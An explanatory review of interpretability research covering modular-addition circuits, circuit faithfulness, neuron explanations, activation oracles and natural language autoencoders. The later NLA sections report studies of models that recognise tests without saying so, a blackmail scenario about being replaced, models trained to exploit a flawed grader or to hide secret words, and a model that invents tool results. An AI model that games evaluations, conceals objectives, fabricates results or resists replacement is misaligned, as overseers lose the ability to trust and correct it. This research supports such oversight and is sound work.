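pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Modulo 113, both 100 + 30 and 67 + 63 equal 17. At frequency 14, a clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums, whereas a pizza gives it 0.52 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Pizza networks compensate for this by using several circles. In one such network, a single circle reached only 33 percent accuracy, but three together reached 91 percent.

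Both kinds of network represent their inputs as points on circles, so this first step alone cannot distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

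The layout partly determines which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied how strongly attention could respond to the input instead of staying constant. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock, and those with weak attention the pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. By a strict measure, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The two well-understood algorithms are therefore not typical of what networks learn, even on this very simple task, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the other arrangements unexplained.

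Whether clocks and pizzas are different algorithms is debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, frequency 14 narrows the answer to 17 and other numbers spaced about eight apart, such as 25 and 33, and the other frequencies eliminate the wrong ones. The two algorithms are the same at this level of description, but only the more detailed description predicts that a pizza will have trouble with 67 + 63.

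### Finding a part that matters and knowing its role

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for working out a network's mechanism from experiments, and modular addition illustrates all of them:

1. *The choice of what to study is a hypothesis.* Nanda and colleagues could have described 512 neurons one at a time, but five frequencies gave a much simpler account.
2. *Information can be present without being used.* The network's first step also contained a sixth frequency, which later steps hardly used.
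3. *A part can matter without anyone knowing what it does.* Removing an important frequency increases the error in a clock, and would do so in a pizza as well.
4. *Knowing what each part does is not the same as knowing how the parts work together.* A researcher who had explained one circle of a pizza network would still have to discover that the others cover for its mistakes.
5. *An explanation should identify what stays the same when other things change.* The frequencies change with the seed, but the formula does not.

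All five depend on measurement, which Hu and colleagues treat as a separate, underlying principle. Networks that multiply modulo 113 illustrate this dependence. Researchers analysed them with the same mathematical tool that had worked for addition, found a jumble of frequencies, and concluded that the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from the tool. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. If you arrange the numbers by exponent, you can see that the network adds the exponents using a few frequencies. The researchers already had all the weights and activations, so in Scheall's terms this was a problem of theory rather than data.

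The third principle is probably the easiest to overlook, because removing a part and seeing the behaviour fail looks like an explanation. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one song region of the brain impairs the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary silencing must have disrupted other circuits, so it doesn't show what the region itself does. Removing an attention head from a language model can mislead researchers in the opposite way, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a part performs and predicting which other quantities will and won't change when someone interferes with it.

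### Swapping and resampling internal states

An *interchange intervention* tests a proposed algorithm by moving an intermediate value from one run of the network to another. Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 113. A researcher thinks it adds the first two, holds the result in certain activations, and then adds the third. For 100, 30 and 5, the intermediate result should be 17 and the answer 22. For 40, 2 and 60, the intermediate result should be 42 and the answer 102. The researcher runs the network on the first set of numbers, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the 17 with the same activations from a run on the second set. If the account is right, the network should now answer 42 + 5 = 47. This is a demanding prediction because 47 is the wrong answer for both sets of numbers.

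*Causal scrubbing* also checks whether the account has left anything out. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers replace activations with those from other inputs that the account treats as equivalent, then check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Activations that the account treats as irrelevant can come from any input. In a clock network, only the sum should matter after the MLP. A researcher can run the network on 100 and 30, put in the MLP's activations from 67 and 63, and expect about the same scores, because both pairs sum to 130. In a pizza network, the same replacement would reduce the right answer's score at frequency 14 from 0.52 to 0.01, so the clock account would fail.

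Many studies use cruder tests that set activations to zero or to their average value, and the choice of method can determine the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites Miller and colleagues, who found that small changes in method greatly changed how well a circuit appeared to match its network.

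### Do circuits in language models pass?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a simple copying task in five versions of the language model Pythia. If a text contains the tokens A B C D and later A B C, the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four ranges of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed sample, and used Conmy's method to find three circuits for each of these five samples in each model, 75 in total. The circuits for rare tokens had more connections than those for common ones, which looked like evidence that the models process rare tokens differently.

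Further tests found no reliable sign of this. Circuits found with one range of tokens worked broadly on the others, and the researchers could swap internal activations between ranges. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most ranges shared were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same range of tokens gave different circuits. The models probably have several redundant routes, and small chance differences determine which ones the search keeps. The tests could detect real differences, because they did so in small networks trained to use two separate methods, but they did not look for differences in the features inside a component.

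They also found that a common way of scoring circuits greatly overstates their accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a component in the circuit, not only the connections that the search selected, and this made some circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate. A researcher who used this method might correctly conclude that the components are enough for the task, but would know little about whether the proposed connections are enough.

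In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits simpler by training transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, fixing every other part of the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

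One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second, which raises the score of the matching mark. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

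Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This explanation implies that the model will make mistakes on long lists. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over 100 tokens, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket over 20 tokens. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model failed to close long nested lists properly. They also made it close a simple list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same kind of mistake on long lists.

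This is good evidence for the bracket account, because the researchers predicted the mistakes from the circuit and then found them in the whole model. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they explained by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues accept that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

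Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found these doubts justified. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 parts were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". Some parts also changed their role once the search had removed the rest of the network. One responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the complete model.

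The clearest failure was on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the complete model still answered correctly 81 percent of the time, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed on the original sentences almost always chose the wrong pronoun on the new ones.

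Drori criticises the search, not sparse training itself. Drori also set unwanted activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. A researcher commenting on the post explains that a search can choose what to remove so that the errors cancel out, and recommends removing many combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts, including combinations chosen to make the circuit fail.

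In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They used a language model to write a short description of the text in which a weight matters. To pass their test, keeping the weight only where the description applied had to restore at least 75 percent of the performance lost by removing it, and keeping it only where the description did not apply had to restore at most 25 percent. On new text, about 15 percent and 10 percent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5 percent and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training therefore seems to make weights easier to interpret, although most remain unexplained. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, which by the third principle of Hu and colleagues is less than knowing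 what it does.

### Several accounts can pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise the more general objection that a network can have many incompatible explanations that all pass. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and accept either.

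The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's activations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

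A wrong account can pass because researchers can choose where in the network to look. In the example with three numbers, suppose the network adds the second and third numbers first. A researcher who swaps the activations that represent the first two inputs will still get 47, although the network never computes their sum. Tools that build a simplified copy of the network can also give a wrong account. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that one such tool, used to trace circuits in production models, can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps that has the same output.

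XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong account has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* provides some evidence from language models by testing every subset of particular groups of neurons. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

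*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with an example that preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which circuit is correct. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the behaviour and so does B alone, which gives two equally small circuits. But if the input is 1 and you set A to 0, the output stays at 1 because of B, whereas the circuit with only A predicts 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, which leaves the correct circuit, with both units. More varied interventions can therefore rule out circuits that ordinary tests accept, although a large network has far too many combinations of interventions to try them all.

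Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network needs to have one true explanation. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. This is a good answer to some disagreements, such as whether clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm. The 75 copying circuits are also less troubling if they are different samples from one redundant mechanism. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, and accepting several levels of description doesn't make two conflicting accounts at the same level both true.

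Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that, in practice, it doesn't matter which account is true if all of them let people predict and control the network. This holds only as long as the accounts agree. Drori's two rules for choosing a pronoun made the same predictions for every sentence used in the search, but opposite predictions when both names had the same gender. Someone who relies on a network in new situations therefore has a practical reason to care which account is true, and can find out by testing the network on inputs where the accounts disagree.

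## Explanations judged by how well they predict activations

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to explain each small circuit by hand, which is far too slow for explaining everything inside a large language model. A computer can test an explanation more quickly by measuring how well a reader can predict an activation from a written description of it.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied this test to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and asked it what the neuron responds to. Given only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at every token of ten passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

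Suppose the description is "years" and the text is "She moved to Oslo in spring 1987". GPT-4 predicts 10 for "1987" and 0 for the other six words. If the real activation is 6 on "1987" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 1, because correlation ignores scale. If the real activation is also 6 on "Oslo", the correlation drops to 0.65.

According to OpenAI's article of the same name, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report an average score of 0.147 for layer 10, with lower scores in deeper layers and larger models. OpenAI also acknowledged that even a high-scoring explanation describes only how a neuron's activations correlate with the text. A neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, but the description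 "full stops" would score equally well either way.

High scores were also a poor guide to accuracy. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) took 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on newly chosen sentences. The neurons responded to only 64 percent of the words that matched their explanations, and only 50 percent of the words they responded to matched the explanations. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

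The original score missed such errors because it used only five random passages, along with five that activated the neuron strongly. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If 1 percent of texts contain "2001", there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of the five random passages does. The label will therefore usually get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to "2001".

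Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to check whether GPT-2 uses these neurons as the descriptions imply. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation from a run with a different year should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence of such effects. The network may spread the information over many neurons, so changing one makes little difference. They also doubt that single neurons are the right thing to describe.

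Researchers have since moved from neurons to features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extends automated descriptions to them. But we can still describe a feature without knowing how the model uses it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) identified 15 features in the smallest GPT-2 that each responded strongly to one name in a name-completion task. Removing a feature weakened the model's preference for that name, but with all 15 removed, the model still chose correctly on 98 percent of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the smallest effects, though 15 is a small sample.

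### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes an activation as input and answers questions about it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model they wanted to examine. The question contains placeholder tokens. At each one, early in the oracle's calculation, they add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*:

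*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|

The vertical bars stand for length, so the added part is always as long as *h*, whichever layer *v* came from.

The team trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the examined model, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle had to reproduce up to 20 tokens before or after the position the activation came from. The team knew the right answers because it had the original text.

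An oracle trained this way could still rely on *text inversion*, recovering the text from the activation and then answering as any reader of that text could. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also asked for information that was missing from the text. One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examined internal states. In another test, they taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for the facts. Oracles for openly available models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without oracle training.

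These results show that activations contain such information and that an oracle can sometimes extract it, but most of the answers in both tests were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that an oracle often guesses when it has little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes four changes to the training meant to reduce vague and invented answers. These changes made the oracles considerably more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

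An oracle's answer also comes without any measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of adding one on the secret-word task. The best was to have the oracle score each word in a list of candidates, which works only if the investigator can list them in advance. The order of the options can also affect an answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages the results from both orderings of the question "in evaluation or in deployment?"

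### Rebuilding an activation from text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One copy of the model under study, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only this text and has to produce the original activation. If *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, then

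loss = average of |*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))|²

where *h* is the activation, which the team first scales to length 1. They report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − loss / (average of |*h* − *m*|²)

Here *m* is the average activation, so a reconstructor that ignored the text and always output *m* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from *m* and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score is 0.7.

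The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their scores kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions, and training rewards the ones that let the reconstructor most closely reconstruct the activation. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the summaries. After training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Each NLA works on a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

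The texts became more informative as the score rose. The team checked this on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. Some of the gains were small; on a classification task, for example, the result for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

They also altered some texts to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the text for the activation at the line break contained the word "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", rebuilt an activation from each version of the text, and added the difference to the model's real activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and about half the completions followed the edit.

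An NLA gives an investigator something to look for without requiring a leading question. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, so the team suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, then found such examples in the training data. By contrast, when the team turned verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One such oracle, asked about a request involving electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

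### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript it declined, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the NLA text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

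To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if the NLA text for any of them referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

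A response is counted if any of its 50 texts is flagged, so even rare grading errors can affect many responses. If the grading were wrong about one text in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5 percent of responses. The comparison with ordinary use makes it unlikely that such errors explain the whole difference. But 26 percent is not an estimate of how often the model recognises SWE-bench, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. On the blackmail test, the measure was even lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test, probably because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

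They had no record of what the model had recognised, so they changed conditions that should affect its recognition. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic reduced the model's measured awareness of being tested or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. As expected, measured awareness rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it.

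In a separate experiment, an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools. The result depended on the choice of layer, since an NLA for a later layer produced text about the model's odd habits but not about the motive behind them.

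### How often the text is wrong

NLA texts contain false claims about the passage the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of these claims substantial, and it stayed roughly flat during training. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations. Claims were also more reliable when they recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens.

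Surprisingly, the errors did not become rarer, even though a false claim ought to mislead the reconstructor. The team deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

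A reader can check an explanation's claims about the passage against the passage itself, but has no similar record for checking claims about what the model is planning or has noticed. Nobody knows whether errors are equally common in both kinds of claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the explanations to form hypotheses, look for recurring themes, and test the hypotheses with other methods.

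### Does identifying a state explain it?

The network that adds modulo 113 shows how a description could get a perfect score without explaining anything. Suppose the network is adding 100 and 30, and a verbalizer describes one of its late activations as "the inputs are 100 and 30". The reconstructor starts as a copy of the network's layers up to that point, so it could learn to run those inputs through them and recover the activation exactly. It could do the same for all 12,769 input pairs, and the variance explained would be 1.

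Yet the text would be the same for a clock network and a pizza network. It contains nothing about circles, frequencies or how later steps get from this activation to the answer 17. The score also doesn't depend on which parts of an activation the network uses. For example, at the first step of Nanda and colleagues' network, restoring the sixth frequency would raise a reconstructor's score, even though later steps hardly used that frequency.

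An NLA for a language model can't simply copy its input in this way, because its text has fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages were longer. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the underlying problem remains, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right activation. An explanation can provide that information and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a witness can describe a suspect's shirt accurately and be mistaken about the crime. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the explanation's account of the activation's role is true.

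In their main example, a text first states that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score might barely change. An experiment that altered the activation could distinguish these accounts, because they imply different changes in the model's answers.

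This seems right about the score, and the garbled texts whose scores kept improving support it. But Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to claims about an activation's role. They concede elsewhere that the wording of such claims can change the reconstruction, and the result then depends on which activations the reconstructor has learned to associate with those words. Experiments are needed to find out how often a false account scores as well as a true one, and their paper, which is philosophical, doesn't include any.

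Defenders of NLAs can also cite the experiments in which editing the texts changed the model's behaviour. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The NLA text mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and added the resulting difference to the activation, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't name any number, so it can't have worked just by making a particular answer more likely.

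Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows a causal connection but not what the state is. It could be a belief about the reward, or only a representation of the instructions. Adding a "penalty" direction might also push the model towards odd numbers even if the original text had been wrong about the activation. The team's comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out. Trying the same edit on a prompt with no reward formula would be a better control. The original behaviour was also fragile, and did not recur when the team used the public version of the model.

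The same objection applies to the tests of awareness. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to more realistic prompts just as a belief about being tested would. Some texts counted as aware, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", fit this reading. The experiment that pushed activations is harder to explain this way, because the team derived its direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. It shows that the verbalizer can detect such a state when researchers add it, but other references to a test may have other causes.

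Šekrst and Geld also argue that independent checks are missing where people most need them, such as when a model may be hiding an objective. This conflicts somewhat with their own proposal to edit the claim about a state's role, rebuild the activation, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies. An investigator could do this without knowing the model's true objective. They also recommend printing the part that identifies the state separately from the part that explains it, marking untested explanations as hypotheses, and publishing the error rate for checkable claims.

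Much of the dispute disappears if one treats an NLA as a tool for reading internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say that it gives no insight into the algorithms a model uses. An investigator can learn from a correct text that a model has registered that it is being tested, which is useful even if nobody knows how the model worked it out. Finding out whether this affected the model's behaviour requires an experiment. All of this assumes that the text identifies the state correctly, which Šekrst and Geld mostly grant.

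### Checking claims one at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested that assumption on an NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Reconstructions from its texts scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of a text rather than its details.

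The figure of 2 percent is a lower limit. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, a related test recovered it only 28 percent of the time. If the test of specific claims missed as often, the true share would be about 7 or 8 percent. The specific facts may also be largely absent from the activation. A *probe*, a simple formula that researchers fit to predict a fact from an activation, recovered them about a third as well as it recovered the gist. If the facts are largely absent, the verbalizer was filling in details that it had no way to read.

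Dingeto found a different fault in small artificial systems where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false words. A pair might always use "mirror" for a lamp, for example. A second reconstructor, trained without seeing the pair's texts, made little use of the false words but still relied on the true ones.

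Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against Dingeto's kind of code, since a translator would turn "mirror" into "miroir" and the reconstructor could still associate it with a lamp. Nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs contain such codes.

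Dingeto's remedy is to change how the model under study is trained, adding simple formulas that must predict chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. Dingeto tried this on a small version of Pythia and then used a fresh probe to check the NLA's claims about which words a passage contained. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a model without the extra training. An adversary who chose the false claims that least harmed the reconstruction score could hide about 87 percent of the damage. Against this adversary, the probe still ranked claims correctly 95 percent of the time on the model with the extra training, but its accuracy fell to chance on the model without it.

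This method protects only facts chosen in advance, and it can't be added to a finished model without further training. It also shows what an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

Some claims do pass a check against known content. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 secret-word models like those in the oracle tests. The verbalizers' texts contained the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. Copying the surrounding passage would not produce the word, so the verbalizers must sometimes do more than text inversion.

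*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it, then searched the NLA texts for signs of this, such as the phrase "mock license records". The results varied so much with the random seed that they did not use the test to compare versions of the method.

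Two descriptions of the same activation can also have little in common. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle's answer and an NLA's text shared only a minority of their concepts. AI readers trying to pick the true account of an activation from several candidates did somewhat worse with the oracle's answer than with the NLA's text. Both descriptions may still be accurate, because an activation carries a lot of information and each description covers only part of it.

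A correct description may also score badly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a reconstructor short labels for sparse-autoencoder features and compared its outputs with the features' directions. The match was almost always very poor. They suspect a flaw in their procedure, because a feature's direction is very different from a complete activation. But a label such as "days of the week" could also describe a feature perfectly and still leave out most of what a reconstructor needs, including the genre of the text and the position in the sentence.

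### Describing differences between activations

Most of an activation reflects what an investigator already knows, such as the language and topic of the text. Subtracting one activation from another can remove this information when both contain it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs can describe what is left.

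The first test used word analogies. If you take the activation for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the result should resemble the one for "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations and four open models, with activations taken at the words themselves, the NLA text contained the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time. The subtracted word almost never appeared. This suggests that the verbalizers respond to the direction of a difference and not just to the words that went into it.

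The team then gave the same prompt to an original model and to a version trained to conceal a secret word, and subtracted one activation from the other. For most of the concealing models, at least one of several texts contained the word. The clearest signal often came from tokens before the user's message, so an investigator could find the word without asking the model anything relevant. At most positions, however, texts that contained the word tended not to mention concealment, and vice versa.

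For Qwen, further training on differences raised the share of texts with the right secret word from 9 to 36 percent, tested on words that were not in that training. For a version of Gemma, the share rose only from 6 to 10 percent. An NLA can also become useless if the model it describes changes too much. Qwen's NLA still worked after light retraining of the model, but failed on a version that Qwen's developers had trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code.

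The method did less well when the change to the model was a tendency rather than a word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used three versions of Qwen that had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports tips. An AI investigator wrote a report on each version, and a grader scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports averaged 2.7 when the investigator used an NLA, 3.2 with an activation oracle, and 3.6 with an older method that needs no training. They averaged 1.8 when the investigator could only chat with the models. The NLA texts nearly always began with genre and format, such as a blog-style tone, and mentioned financial advice only in passing, if at all. Genre and format probably help to rebuild the activation, but the investigator took them for the main finding and usually missed the harmful advice.

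## Evidence from large deployed models and the dispute over what oversight needs

A natural language autoencoder leaves out how a model computed an activation and what later steps do with it. Anthropic's *attribution graphs* are an attempt to trace both. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

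### Building a replacement model

Neurons in a language model's MLPs often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and adds to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

*a*(*l*) = *g*(*E*(*l*) *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = *D*(1→*l*) *a*(1) + *D*(2→*l*) *a*(2) + … + *D*(*l*→*l*) *a*(*l*)

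Here *x*(*l*) is the activation at layer *l*, *a*(*l*) holds the strengths of that layer's features, *E* and *D* are learned weights, and *g* sets values below a threshold to zero. Training brings *ŷ* close to the real MLP output while penalising having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at a typical token, and left a reconstruction error of about 22 percent. In a smaller 18-layer model, running the features in place of the MLPs gave the same next token as the original model in only about half the test cases.

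For a single prompt, the researchers can remove the mismatch by adding the exact error back at each layer and fixing the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each position) at their values in the real model. The patched substitute then reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. These corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the substitute and the model work in the same way.

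With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its activation multiplied by a weight, as between two units in a simple network. The graph shows these influences from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so the researchers keep only the most influential features, usually about a tenth, and group similar ones by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A second path leads directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California. Haiku then output "Sacramento".

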